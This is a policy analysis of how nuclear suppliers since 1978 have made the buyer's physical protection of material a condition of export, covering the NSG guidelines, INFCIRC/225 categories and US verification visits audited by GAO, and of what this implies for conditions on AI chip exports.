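# Physical protection as a condition of nuclear supply, and what it shows for conditions on AI chips

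## Nuclear suppliers, safeguards and physical protection

Physical protection is the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures that protect nuclear material and facilities from theft, misuse and sabotage. Since 1978 the main exporters of nuclear goods have made it a condition of supply. A state that wants to buy reactor fuel, a reactor or an enrichment plant must agree with the seller on how well it will guard them. Buyers also promise not to build a bomb with the goods and not to pass them on without getting the same assurances from the recipient. Those promises are better known, but physical protection differs from them because it affects how the buyer runs its own laboratories, power stations and storage sites.

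Governments that export AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI systems, could make similar demands. Besides deciding who may have the chips, they could ask buyers to meet standards at home, such as securing their data centres against intruders or operating powerful AI systems only under agreed safety rules. Nuclear suppliers have made physical protection a condition of supply for nearly fifty years. The questions are how they set the standard, how they found out whether recipients met it, what they did when recipients fell short, and how much of that experience applies to chips.

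### How nuclear material goes astray

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with 20% or more U-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). It can be used in bombs, but it entered international trade because some research reactors use it as fuel. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Radiation from the spent fuel makes the plutonium in it very hard to steal or handle. Once a reprocessing plant has chemically separated the plutonium, people can carry and work it with fairly simple precautions.

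A bomb requires only a small amount of nuclear material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. For a yield of 20 kilotons, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb, a builder with low technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 16 kg of HEU. A highly skilled builder would need 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of HEU. Sixteen kilograms of uranium metal fill less than a litre. Outsiders cannot test these estimates against real weapon designs, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but enough material for a bomb could be removed without a lorry.

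Nuclear material can end up in a weapon if the state that owns it diverts it or if somebody steals it. Precautions against one of these do little to prevent the other, because guards will not stop the government that employs them, and inspectors who visit periodically will not stop a thief.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, describes safeguards in *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* as technical measures by which it independently verifies a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. *Diversion and Non-Compliance* (2022), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), defines diversion as using material covered by a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits. In practice, the state keeps accounts of its material and reports them, and IAEA inspectors check the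 accounts against what they find.

Physical protection deals with the thief and the saboteur. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, show how far this changes the work, even where both systems count the same containers:

- **Timing.** The IAEA sets its inspection intervals by how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it measures timely detection in months. A facility's security staff want to notice the loss of grams, and quickly enough to get them back.
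- **Bookkeeping zones.** Operators record what enters and leaves a defined area. Inspectors can work with a few large areas, possibly one for a whole site. Security staff prefer many small ones, each with a responsible person, because a small area shows where the loss happened.
- **Controls inside the plant.** Security relies on measures such as the two-person rule, under which nobody handles the material alone, and on radiation detectors at the exits. Safeguards use seals and surveillance but lack these layers.

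The IAEA is not responsible for guarding the material either. When it negotiated the model text for safeguards agreements after 1970, it held that control of the material was the state's exclusive responsibility and that monitoring physical protection was outside its remit. A country can therefore keep accurate accounts of its material and still protect it poorly. Larsen and colleagues write that some states wrongly assume that safeguarded material is also secure enough. The terminology adds to the confusion, because in some countries "safeguards" means security.

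The IAEA did offer advice on physical protection. In June 1972 it prepared a booklet of recommendations, which became the basis for INFCIRC/225, the information circular that has carried its recommendations on the subject since 1975. According to the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the 1977 revision contains guidance on theft of nuclear material in use, storage and transport, with provisions on sabotage. Governments could ignore this advice, but an exporter had more leverage than the IAEA because it could refuse to ship.

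### From the treaty to the London guidelines

Early conditions on nuclear exports were aimed at diversion by states rather than theft. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970. Under Article III.2, each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so from 1971 to 1974 fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered and on what terms they would export.

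The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the Zangger Committee's account of the result. The members drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards. For sales to states outside the NPT, they attached three conditions, none of which concerned physical protection: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to another state outside the NPT unless that state also accepted safeguards.

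On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. India had extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel of CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada, and the United States had supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The test was an example of the first route, with the state itself as the user, and it exposed gaps in the existing arrangements. Neither India nor France, a major exporter, was a party to the NPT, and France belonged to no committee that worked under the treaty.

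*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes American records showing that officials were considering both routes within weeks. Kissinger, then Secretary of State, conceded to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". A July paper for his staff warned that new nuclear-armed states, or "even subnational groups", could threaten the United States with nuclear violence. By late August his advisers were recommending a conference of nuclear exporters to agree on controls over transfers, "including safeguards and security measures". Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public one.

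Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, follows the talks through British archives. The American invitation of 1974 already listed "appropriate requirements for the physical protection of materials and facilities" among its five goals. Seven governments met in London from 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They agreed quickly on a trigger list and on most of the guidelines, and the 1975 version already had a provision on physical protection. They could not agree on whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities or only on the goods supplied. France refused the wider rule, and the group adopted it only in 1992. Physical protection reached furthest into the recipient's daily management, but by Stewart's account it was among the easier demands for the suppliers to agree on. This was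 probably because it did not shut France or any other supplier out of a market, and the recipients who would have to pay for the guards took no part in the talks.

The group widened to fifteen governments, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and decided in September 1977 to publish its guidelines. Leaks had already appeared in the press, and companies needed to know the rules. On 11 January 1978 the governments sent letters to the head of the IAEA, who circulated them the following month as INFCIRC/254. The group then did not meet in full again until March 1991. Stewart attributes the revival mainly to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The London club came to be known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and now has 48 participating governments.

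### Guidelines without legal force

In the 1978 letters that open the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), each government announces its own decision to "act in accordance with the principles" in the attached text. The governments signed no agreement with one another. Canada added that it would apply further principles of its own, and Italy said that the undertaking could not limit its rights under the NPT. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote separately to say that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology transfer because they lacked the necessary laws.

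The group took this loose form largely because of French reluctance. France told the Americans at the outset that it would not accept institutions to formalise whatever the group agreed, and its diplomats feared joining what poorer countries would see as a cartel. Kissinger promised them that the group would proceed by consensus. But the suppliers also had a reason to act together, because a state that imposed strict terms alone could lose the sale to a laxer competitor. Even before the Indian test, American officials had worried that France would undercut the others. The 1978 letters express the aim of removing safeguards and non-proliferation assurances "from the field of commercial competition".

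The guidelines take effect through national law. A company that wants to export an item on the trigger list applies to its own government for a licence. That government obtains formal assurances from the recipient's government, often as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement, the bilateral agreement under which a supplier exports nuclear goods. It then grants or refuses the licence under its own rules. The 2016 revision, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), calls on suppliers to have export licensing regulations, enforcement measures and penalties for violations. It also leaves each supplier free to add conditions as a matter of national policy. Any obligation on a recipient therefore comes from its agreement with a particular supplier, not from the guidelines.

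The Nuclear Suppliers Group says on its website that it takes no collective decisions on licences, and NTI notes in its profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that such a voluntary association has no formal means to enforce compliance. The group also reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. It gives no figures, but if its own account is right, refusals over poor guarding alone must have been very rare.

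Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have long objected that suppliers impose requirements on them without giving them a say. The NSG answers that its members apply the same conditions to one another, and that most of them are also importers. This is a better answer to the charge of a double standard than to the objection that non-members have no say in the rules.

### Four kinds of supply condition

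Exporters ask for several things at once, and the differences between them matter for any comparison with chips.

A *diversion condition* concerns where the goods go and what the recipient may not use them for. The term is a little wider than diversion in the safeguards sense, since it also covers promises about resale. Under paragraph 2 of the guidelines, suppliers should authorise a transfer only once the recipient government has formally excluded any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. Safeguards also count as diversion conditions, even though they bring inspectors into the recipient's plants, because the inspectors are there to check a promise about use.

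A *conduct condition* concerns how the recipient runs its own facilities or activities. Under the rules on enrichment plants, for example, a supplier should seek a legally binding undertaking that the recipient will not modify or operate the plant to produce uranium enriched above 20%. The limit applies to the plant's daily operation even if the plant is entirely peaceful and stays where the supplier built it.

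Some conduct conditions are *security conditions*, which require protection against theft, intrusion or sabotage. Physical protection is the nuclear example. The supplier and recipient agree on the levels of protection, and the recipient government is responsible for the measures. Unlike a promise not to build a bomb, which a country can keep by refraining, a security condition requires continuing work such as paying guards and repairing alarms, and an outsider may learn of a lapse only after something has gone missing. Its purpose is still close to that of a diversion condition. The NSG justifies physical protection on the ground that it helps prevent theft and illicit transfer, and so keeps the supplier's material from reaching someone to whom the supplier would never have sold it.

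A *safety condition* is a conduct condition meant to prevent harm from the recipient's own authorised activity, such as a reactor accident. Such harm can occur without theft or a hidden weapons programme, if the recipient carries out the agreed activity badly. The 2016 guidelines require a state that wants enrichment or reprocessing technology to have committed itself to IAEA safety standards and to adhere to the accepted international safety conventions. This condition applies much more narrowly than physical protection, which covers all nuclear material and facilities on the trigger list.

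## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks of recipients on physical protection

The rule on physical protection is three short clauses, 3(a) to 3(c), in Part 1 of the group's guidelines, which covers goods made for nuclear use. Part 2 covers goods that also have other industrial uses. Annex C to Part 1, which is four pages long, sorts nuclear material into three categories and gives minimum protection measures for each. INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, gives more detail.

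### Paragraph 3

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) contains the suppliers' guidelines, as revised in June 2013. Under clause 3(a), all nuclear materials and facilities on the trigger list should have "effective physical protection levels to prevent unauthorized use and handling". These levels should be consistent with the IAEA's recommendations, particularly those in INFCIRC/225.

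The clause covers power reactors, fuel factories and stores of low-enriched fuel as well as plutonium and HEU. Only small exports are exempt. For example, the trigger list leaves out natural uranium if a supplier sends a country less than 500 kg of it within twelve months. The clause is much less exact about how good the protection must be. Neither paragraph 3 nor Annex C has a test for "effective", such as a time limit in minutes for armed responders to arrive.

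Clause 3(b) makes the recipient's government responsible for physical protection measures on its own territory, so it writes the regulations and ensures that guards are hired. The supplier and recipient agree on the levels of protection those measures must reach, meaning how well a site must resist an intruder, and the recipient decides how to reach them.

This arrangement can leave the supplier knowing very little about the recipient's physical protection. Under Annex C, suppliers should ask which agencies are responsible for levels of protection and for recovering stolen material, and both sides should name contact points. Neither paragraph 3 nor Annex C gives the supplier a right of access or requires the recipient to report on its fences and alarms. When the United States sent officials to look at foreign sites, it had to rely on its own agreements and the hosts' permission.

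Paragraph 3 is also worded more softly than the paragraphs around it. Under paragraph 2, suppliers should authorise an export "only upon formal governmental assurances" that exclude nuclear explosives, and the paragraphs on safeguards and retransfer have similar wording. Under paragraph 3, the levels of physical protection "should be the subject of an agreement", but the export licence does not depend on that agreement being reached or the protection being in place. The paragraph on breaches covers poor protection only in general terms. If a supplier believes that a recipient has violated an understanding that results from the guidelines, the suppliers should consult promptly, and each should consider suspending its exports in the meantime. They should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear supplies. A recipient that neglected the agreed protection could face these measures,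 but the paragraph's examples are a nuclear explosion and a breach of safeguards. Its more specific provisions, such as an extraordinary meeting of the group within a month, apply only to safeguards and non-proliferation duties.

The difference is probably smaller in practice. In its explanatory paper on the guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group treats formal government assurances as a precondition of a transfer, and a supplier can obtain the promise on physical protection in the same exchange of letters. The UK government tells most exporters to allow four months to obtain an assurance. Some arrive within weeks and a few take more than a year, and governments outside the group tend to be slower. These times don't include checking whether the recipient keeps the promise.

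Under clause 3(c), the parties make special arrangements "in each case" to define who is responsible for transport. A shipment may leave the supplier's jurisdiction, cross the sea and pass through a third country before it reaches the buyer, and it would be most vulnerable to theft where each side thinks the other is in charge. The guidelines contain no general rule on where responsibility passes, but Annex C requires the parties to agree beforehand on the time, place and procedure of the handover.

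Under paragraph 1, the guidelines apply only to exports for peaceful purposes to non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states are the five that had tested a device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A supplier that sells fuel to France therefore has no duty under paragraph 3 to agree on a level of protection. India first tested in 1974, so it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

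The guidelines' controls on retransfer apply to transfers to any state. A recipient that passes goods on must obtain the same assurances it gave its own supplier, so the new recipient should also have to promise physical protection. Annex C also contains the sentence "In this context these requirements should apply to all States", which dates from 1978. The guidelines do not make clear whether this means that nuclear-weapon states should guard their material to the same levels, or only that suppliers should treat all their customers alike.

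### From the suppliers' standard to the IAEA's

In the text that the IAEA circulated in 1978, clause 3(a) ended by saying that the levels of protection "have been agreed by suppliers, taking account of international recommendations". The suppliers set the standard themselves after considering the IAEA's advice. A comparison table attached to the 2013 revision shows the same sentence, with one word added, in the previous revision. In June 2013 the suppliers removed the reference to their own agreement and asked for levels consistent with the IAEA's recommendations. They made the same change in the opening paragraph of the annex, which was Annex B in 1978 and Annex C by 2013.

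This gave recipients more of a say in the standard. Any IAEA member state can sit on the committee that reviews the agency's security guidance, while only members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can amend the group's guidelines. The change partly answers the old complaint that suppliers write rules for countries outside the group. Those countries still had no vote on whether to make the IAEA's text a condition of supply.

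The standard can now also rise without a decision by the suppliers, who need unanimous consent to change the guidelines. Clause 3(a) refers to INFCIRC/225 without a revision number, and paragraph 13 says suppliers should promote its implementation "as amended from time to time", so the reference seems to cover each new edition. A particular recipient's obligations still come from its own agreement with its supplier, which may refer to an older edition.

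The suppliers did not carry the change through the whole text. Clause 3(b) still refers to "the terms agreed upon amongst suppliers". Annex C still describes INFCIRC/225 as "a useful basis for guiding recipient States", which is weaker than saying that protection should be consistent with it. The suppliers also keep their own table of categories, which they update by mutual agreement. If the IAEA changed a threshold in its version, a recipient could face two conflicting tables.

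The current edition of the guidelines is Revision 15 of Part 1, which was published on 21 April 2026, according to the group's slides for an event at the NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). It consolidates the decisions of the group's plenary meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* lists the two previous revisions, Revision 13 in November 2016 and Revision 14 in October 2019.

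Physical protection is still paragraph 3 in the outline on those slides, and clause 3(a) of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) opens with the same words as it did in 2013. The recent changes the group has described are technical changes to its lists of goods. The 2025 example on the slides is a new temperature range for turboexpanders, a kind of gas-cooling machine on the dual-use list.

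According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, the group announces changes after each annual meeting and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years. Each government decides whether to apply a change when it is announced or wait until it is published. The group encourages prompt adoption, but two exporters can work from different texts for a few years.

### The three categories

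Annex C ranks material mainly by how useful it would be for making a bomb. The ranking depends on the element, the isotope, the quantity, the enrichment and whether the material has been in a reactor. The table below gives the thresholds. For uranium, the weights cover only the U-235 or U-233 in the material. U-233 is a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
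|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
| U-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
| U-235 in fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | 1 kg or less |
| U-235 in fresh uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg |
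| U-235 in fresh uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium or low-enriched fuel (under 10% fissile) | None | No minimum quantity | None |

The Category I thresholds are close to the amounts a bomb might need. The plutonium threshold is 2 kg, a little below the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate of what a highly skilled builder would need. The HEU threshold is 5 kg of U-235, which leaves almost no margin. Someone who stole the material from two Category II stores could have enough for a weapon. Annex C does not specify whether a recipient should count its material by room, building or site.

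Each category has minimum measures for use and storage and for transport:

| Category | Use and storage | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access | Prior arrangements among sender, recipient and carrier; for international shipments, prior agreement on the handover of responsibility |
| II | A protected area with constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, a physical barrier and a few controlled entrances, or an equivalent | As for Category III |
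| I | A highly protected area: the Category II measures, entry only for people who have passed a trustworthiness check, and guards in close contact with response forces | As for Category III, plus constant escorts and close contact with response forces |

These demands are modest. A locked room with a list of people allowed in would probably satisfy Category III. Category II adds a barrier watched by people or electronic devices. Category I mostly adds requirements about people. The recipient needs guards who can call for help, and it has to check whether its own employees can be trusted, because a technician with a pass can get through a barrier that would stop a stranger.

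A small change in the material can greatly affect what a recipient must provide. If a supplier ships 30 kg of fresh uranium enriched to exactly 20% for a research reactor, the shipment contains 30 × 0.20 = 6 kg of U-235. This is above the 5 kg threshold for Category I, so the recipient must provide vetted staff, guards and a response force.

Now suppose the supplier enriches the fuel to 19.75%, a common level for research reactors because it is just under the 20% line. The same 6 kg of U-235 then comes in about 30.4 kg of uranium. Category II begins at 10 kg of U-235 in this enrichment band, so the shipment falls into Category III, which requires only an area with controlled access. An extra 400 g of uranium, nearly all of it the inert isotope U-238, has moved the shipment from Category I to Category III. The supplier would have to ship almost 51 kg of uranium at this enrichment to reach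 Category II. At 5% enrichment, the same 6 kg of U-235 would be spread through 120 kg of uranium and fall outside all three categories, so the recipient would need only to follow "prudent management practice".

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb rises steadily as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20%, but the governments had to draw the line somewhere. At 20%, a bomb would take hundreds of kilograms, far more than the 30 kg in the example, unless the thief could enrich the uranium further. Uranium enriched to 93% is much more dangerous than uranium at 20%, yet both are in Category I. A tonne of uranium at 19.75% contains nearly 200 kg of U-235 but is still in Category II, because the table has no Category I for uranium enriched to less than 20%. A recipient can therefore satisfy its supplier and spend less on guarding its fuel by switching its reactor to fuel below 20%, which is also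 less useful to a thief.

The table counts the radiation from irradiated fuel as partial protection against theft. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is in Category II, one level above the fresh fuel it came from, because it now contains plutonium. If fuel was in Category I or II when fresh, the recipient may protect it at one level lower while its radiation exceeds 100 rads an hour at one metre. Below that rate the fuel counts as unirradiated again, so a recipient's duties can become stricter years after delivery because the fuel has cooled in its pond. The threshold is fairly low for protecting against theft. At 100 rads an hour, a thief would have to spend about four hours at one metre to receive a dose likely to be fatal without treatment, and a robbery can be much quicker than that.

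### What INFCIRC/225 adds to Annex C

The minimum measures in Annex C have stayed the same since 1978, while the IAEA has revised its recommendations several times. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) lists revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2010. The 2010 version is Revision 5, published as number 13 in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series. Its category table is much like the suppliers', but it gives far more detail on how to protect the materials listed.

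Revision 5 starts from a national threat assessment. The state's police, intelligence services and nuclear regulator work out who might attack, in what numbers and with what weapons, and whether an employee might help them. For Category I material, and for sites where sabotage could release a great deal of radioactivity, they use this assessment to write a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that the protection must be able to defeat. Annex C has no such step, so its minimum measures are the same for a store in a peaceful suburb and one in a province with an armed insurgency.

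Under the graded approach, protection should increase with the threat, how attractive the material is to a thief, and the harm that theft or sabotage would cause. The three categories in Annex C are a simple version of this approach. Revision 5 has a separate scale for sabotage, based on the radiation an attack could release. The two scales can give very different results for the same site. Fresh fuel at a power station is in Category III against theft because a thief could do little with it, but an attack on the cooling of the reactor next door could contaminate a region.

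Defence in depth means that an intruder has to overcome several layers of different kinds. Under Revision 5, a protected area sits inside a limited access area and, for Category I, an inner area sits inside the protected area. Detection, delay and response have to work together. If a thief needs twelve minutes to get from the outer fence to the vault and out again, and the guards need eight minutes to arrive, an alarm on the fence gives them time to stop the theft. If the first alarm is on the vault door, when the thief needs only five more minutes, the guards arrive three minutes late. A thicker fence would not help them, because it delays the thief only before the alarm. A fence and a guard force can therefore each meet Annex C and still fail to stop a theft, which is why Revision 5 also recommends regular tests of the whole system, including exercises with mock attackers at the most sensitive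 sites.

Revision 5 treats sabotage as a separate danger. Annex C does not name sabotage, but it lists "any assault" among the things that Category I measures should detect and prevent. Under Revision 5, the state decides which radiological consequences would be unacceptable. The operator then identifies the equipment whose destruction could cause them and places the most critical of it in separately protected "vital areas". The recommendations also cover the computers that run security and safety systems, which the suppliers had little reason to consider in 1978.

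All this makes the standard better, but harder for an outsider to check. A visitor using Annex C can look for a barrier and a guard. To judge whether a site satisfies INFCIRC/225, the visitor would also have to know what threat the state has assumed, and states keep that secret because attackers could use it to work out what they need to bring. A recipient could assume a weak attacker and easily meet its own standard. Paragraph 3 does not entitle suppliers to more information, so those who want it have to get it through trust or bargaining.

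The IAEA is revising the recommendations again. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI, 2025) reports that consultants on the IAEA's main security publications held their third meeting in Vienna in August 2025, with the institute's chief executive among the experts. WNTI also lists a plan for a sixth revision of INFCIRC/225, and NTI (2026) published proposals for strengthening the text in March 2026. When the IAEA finishes, suppliers will be able to cite a new standard, but existing agreements may not change at the same time.

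### Whether a rule against theft is a conduct condition

Some readers may see paragraph 3 as a diversion condition aimed at thieves rather than a conduct condition. The supplier wants to keep its uranium out of a bomb, and it matters little to the supplier whether a government diverts the uranium or a thief steals it. On this view, how the recipient manages its own site matters only as a means of preventing theft.

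Much in the guidelines supports this reading. Clause 3(a) says the purpose of physical protection is to prevent unauthorised use and handling. The category table sorts material by its usefulness to a bomb-maker and disregards how much damage an accident or an attack on the site could do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says it widened the guidelines' scope in 2002 to counter "diversion of nuclear exports to nuclear terrorism", so the group itself uses "diversion" for theft by terrorists.

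A conduct condition is defined by what the recipient has to do, whatever the supplier's reason for asking. A government could keep every promise about use and resale and still breach any agreement that follows Annex C by storing 10 kg of supplied plutonium in a padlocked shed, even if nobody stole it. To comply, it would have to build a barrier, hire guards and check its scientists' backgrounds, which are all decisions about how the country runs its own facility.

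Sabotage is harder to fit into the objection. An attacker who wrecks a reactor's cooling system diverts nothing, and most of the harm falls on the recipient's own people and their neighbours. Since 2013, clause 3(a) has referred to IAEA recommendations that cover sabotage. A recipient could reply that the clause's purpose is still to prevent unauthorised use and handling, and that the advice on sabotage applies only so far as it serves that purpose. This is arguable, but the clause applies to facilities as well as materials, and it refers to the recommendations without making an exception for sabotage.

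Paragraph 3 is therefore a conduct condition, but its purpose is mostly to prevent diversion. An exporter of AI chips that required a data centre to keep out thieves and hackers would be asking for much the same kind of thing as nuclear suppliers have asked for since 1978. Paragraph 3 gives far less support to an exporter that wants a say in what the buyer's own staff do with the chips, because a recipient that guarded its reactor perfectly would satisfy the paragraph even if it ran the reactor carelessly.

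## How the United States checked the security of the material it exported

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act took effect on 10 March 1978, eight weeks after the London suppliers sent their guidelines to the IAEA. It amended the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs American nuclear exports. The amendment made the recipient's physical protection a condition of the export licence, which paragraph 3 of the suppliers' guidelines does not do. But the 1978 Act gave American officials no right to visit the recipient's sites after an export, and for decades they often did not know how well other countries were guarding American material, or even where it was.

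### The promise and the licence

A recipient first promises physical protection in its nuclear cooperation agreement. The U.S. Code requires the agreement to guarantee adequate physical security for any nuclear material the United States transfers, and for any special nuclear material (plutonium, U-233 and enriched uranium) the recipient produces with it. A country that runs a reactor on American fuel must therefore also guard the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Officials call all this material "US-obligated". The guarantee does not cover the recipient's other nuclear material. The U.S. Code includes adequate security for all of a nation's nuclear activities in a separate list of policies, not in the terms required of each agreement.

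Congress left the level of protection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear exports. The U.S. Code's *Regulations establishing levels of physical security to protect facilities and material* gave the NRC sixty days to issue rules. The NRC had to set levels that it judged adequate and that were at least as strict as any international guidelines to which the United States subscribed.

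When a company applies to export a reactor or its fuel, the NRC reviews the application against the criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export licensing criteria*. Most of these are meant to prevent diversion and cover safeguards, weapons and resale. The third requires adequate physical security for the exported goods and for any special nuclear material made with them. A shorter list, which does not include physical security, applies to lesser nuclear equipment.

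As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security standards* counts a recipient's measures as "adequate" only if they give protection "at least comparable" to that set out in Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225. The NRC relies on written assurances from the recipient's government and on what officials learn from country visits, exchanges of information and other sources. It makes one finding for the whole country, which it can revise, even if the country's power stations are well guarded and a university reactor is not.

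In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this worked. Officials told the auditors that the recipient's government repeats its promise in diplomatic notes before each transfer. According to the NRC, this ensures that the recipient's government knows and accepts the terms. The NRC also said that once the goods are abroad, the Atomic Energy Act gives the US government no power to enforce compliance, through inspections or otherwise.

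The regulation refers to one numbered edition of the IAEA's recommendations, so it does not change automatically when the IAEA revises them. The IAEA published Revision 5 in January 2011, and the NRC adopted it in July 2014. In GAO's follow-up audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), an NRC official said partners are expected to guard all material to the edition the regulation currently cites, even material shipped under an earlier one. A foreign government may not feel bound by an American regulation, but it has a reason to comply if it wants another licence.

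### Visits by permission

GAO auditors read all 27 cooperation agreements in force in 2011, most of them with individual countries and one with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They found that none gave the United States a right to verify whether a partner was guarding American material adequately. In all but three, which predate the 1978 Act, the partner promises adequate security. Most also provide for the two sides to review the security measures and consult about them. American officials can therefore ask to see a site, but the host can refuse. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have a right under the country's safeguards agreement to enter the same site to check the uranium.

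India and Japan had accepted terms closer to a right of access. A document negotiated under the 2008 agreement with India provides for consultation visits to two reprocessing plants. If the IAEA is not applying the required safeguards, the 1988 agreement with Japan gives either side access to places and data, but only to account for the material.

The United States can demand its material back from a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Poor security does not trigger this right, which the United States had never used as of 2011. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Act 1954* also allows the United States to suspend cooperation with countries that have not ratified the convention on physical protection, but a country can ratify the convention and still have poor security.

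American teams began making physical protection visits to foreign sites in 1974, before the law required partners to promise anything about security. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads most of them, and the State Department, the NRC and other agencies also take part. The team first discusses the country's security rules with its government and then looks at the site, often a research reactor that uses HEU. Afterwards it briefs the government and may recommend improvements.

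Hosts disagreed about how useful the visits were. Representatives of one site described a recent visit as a "tour" and told GAO that the Americans had left nothing in writing. DOE rejected that description and said it had explained its assessment to government officials orally. Officials in another country said they had learned "quite a lot". By February 2011 DOE had begun handing over the slides from its closing briefings.

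Hosts could also dispute the standard. In the early 2000s a team found numerous problems at a research reactor, and the site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA's recommendations were open to interpretation. The recommendations do leave each state to decide what threat its sites must withstand. The auditors also had trouble getting access themselves. At one site with Category I material, the hosts let them look at the new fences but not enter the building.

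Officials chose which countries to visit mainly by the type, amount and form of the American material they held, and gave priority to those with Category I quantities of HEU or plutonium. In 1987 the NRC recommended a return visit to each Category I country at least every five years, and the agencies adopted this as a goal. GAO found no agreed plan for meeting it. In 2009 DOE had a list of ten priority countries but had not discussed it with the State Department or the NRC.

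### What the teams found

GAO carried out the audit from September 2010 to June 2011 and published a summary of its classified report in September 2011. The auditors studied records of visits since 1974 and compared them with American export records. They also went to four countries, which they chose partly for the amounts of material sent there. They warned that the views they heard there might not represent those of other partners.

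The audit covers the teams' findings from 1994 through 2010, when they made 55 visits, or about three a year. Sites met the IAEA's recommendations on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the agencies' records were missing.

GAO summarised this as success on about 50% of visits, which is right if the total includes the seven visits with unknown results. Without them, sites passed on 27 of 48 visits, or 56%. If all seven had passed, the figure would be 62%. In its reply to the agencies, GAO wrote that countries had failed to meet the recommendations in about half the cases, which slightly overstates the known failure rate. Sites were known to have failed on 38% of all visits, or 44% of those with a known result.

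These figures don't measure how well partners guard American material in general, because the visits were not a random sample. Officials favoured research reactors with HEU and sites where an earlier team had found poor protection, and paid less attention to power stations with low-enriched fuel. A site that failed twice also counts twice. The results could therefore make protection look worse than it is at the average site.

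Other features of the visits could have made security look better than it was. Every visit needed the host's permission, so a government could keep a team away from a bad site or delay the visit until it had made repairs. Some hosts were also waiting for an American export licence, which gave them a reason to prepare. The records do not show which effect was larger.

But even without a random sample, the 21 failures show that sites holding American material repeatedly fell short, although nearly all the agreements guaranteed adequate security. A supplier that relied on the guarantee alone would have missed these cases.

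The agencies had no complete list of countries with Category I material, so the auditors used records of exports, returned fuel and earlier visits to estimate which countries had such material. They adjusted their list after hearing from DOE and the NRC. By this estimate, the teams met the five-year goal in two countries between 1987 and 2010 and missed it in 21.

The auditors also identified 12 facilities that had received Category I quantities of HEU but had never had a visit from an interagency team. Interagency teams had also never visited four other facilities where such material was due to stay. DOE officials told GAO that these four were adequately protected and not a priority. They may have had good evidence for this from sources other than team visits.

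American teams were slow to return to sites that had failed a check. In 13 of the 21 cases, the next visit came five years or more after the first. The audit accounts for seven of the other eight. The United States removed the material within five years in three cases, a team returned within five years in two, and two were too recent to judge.

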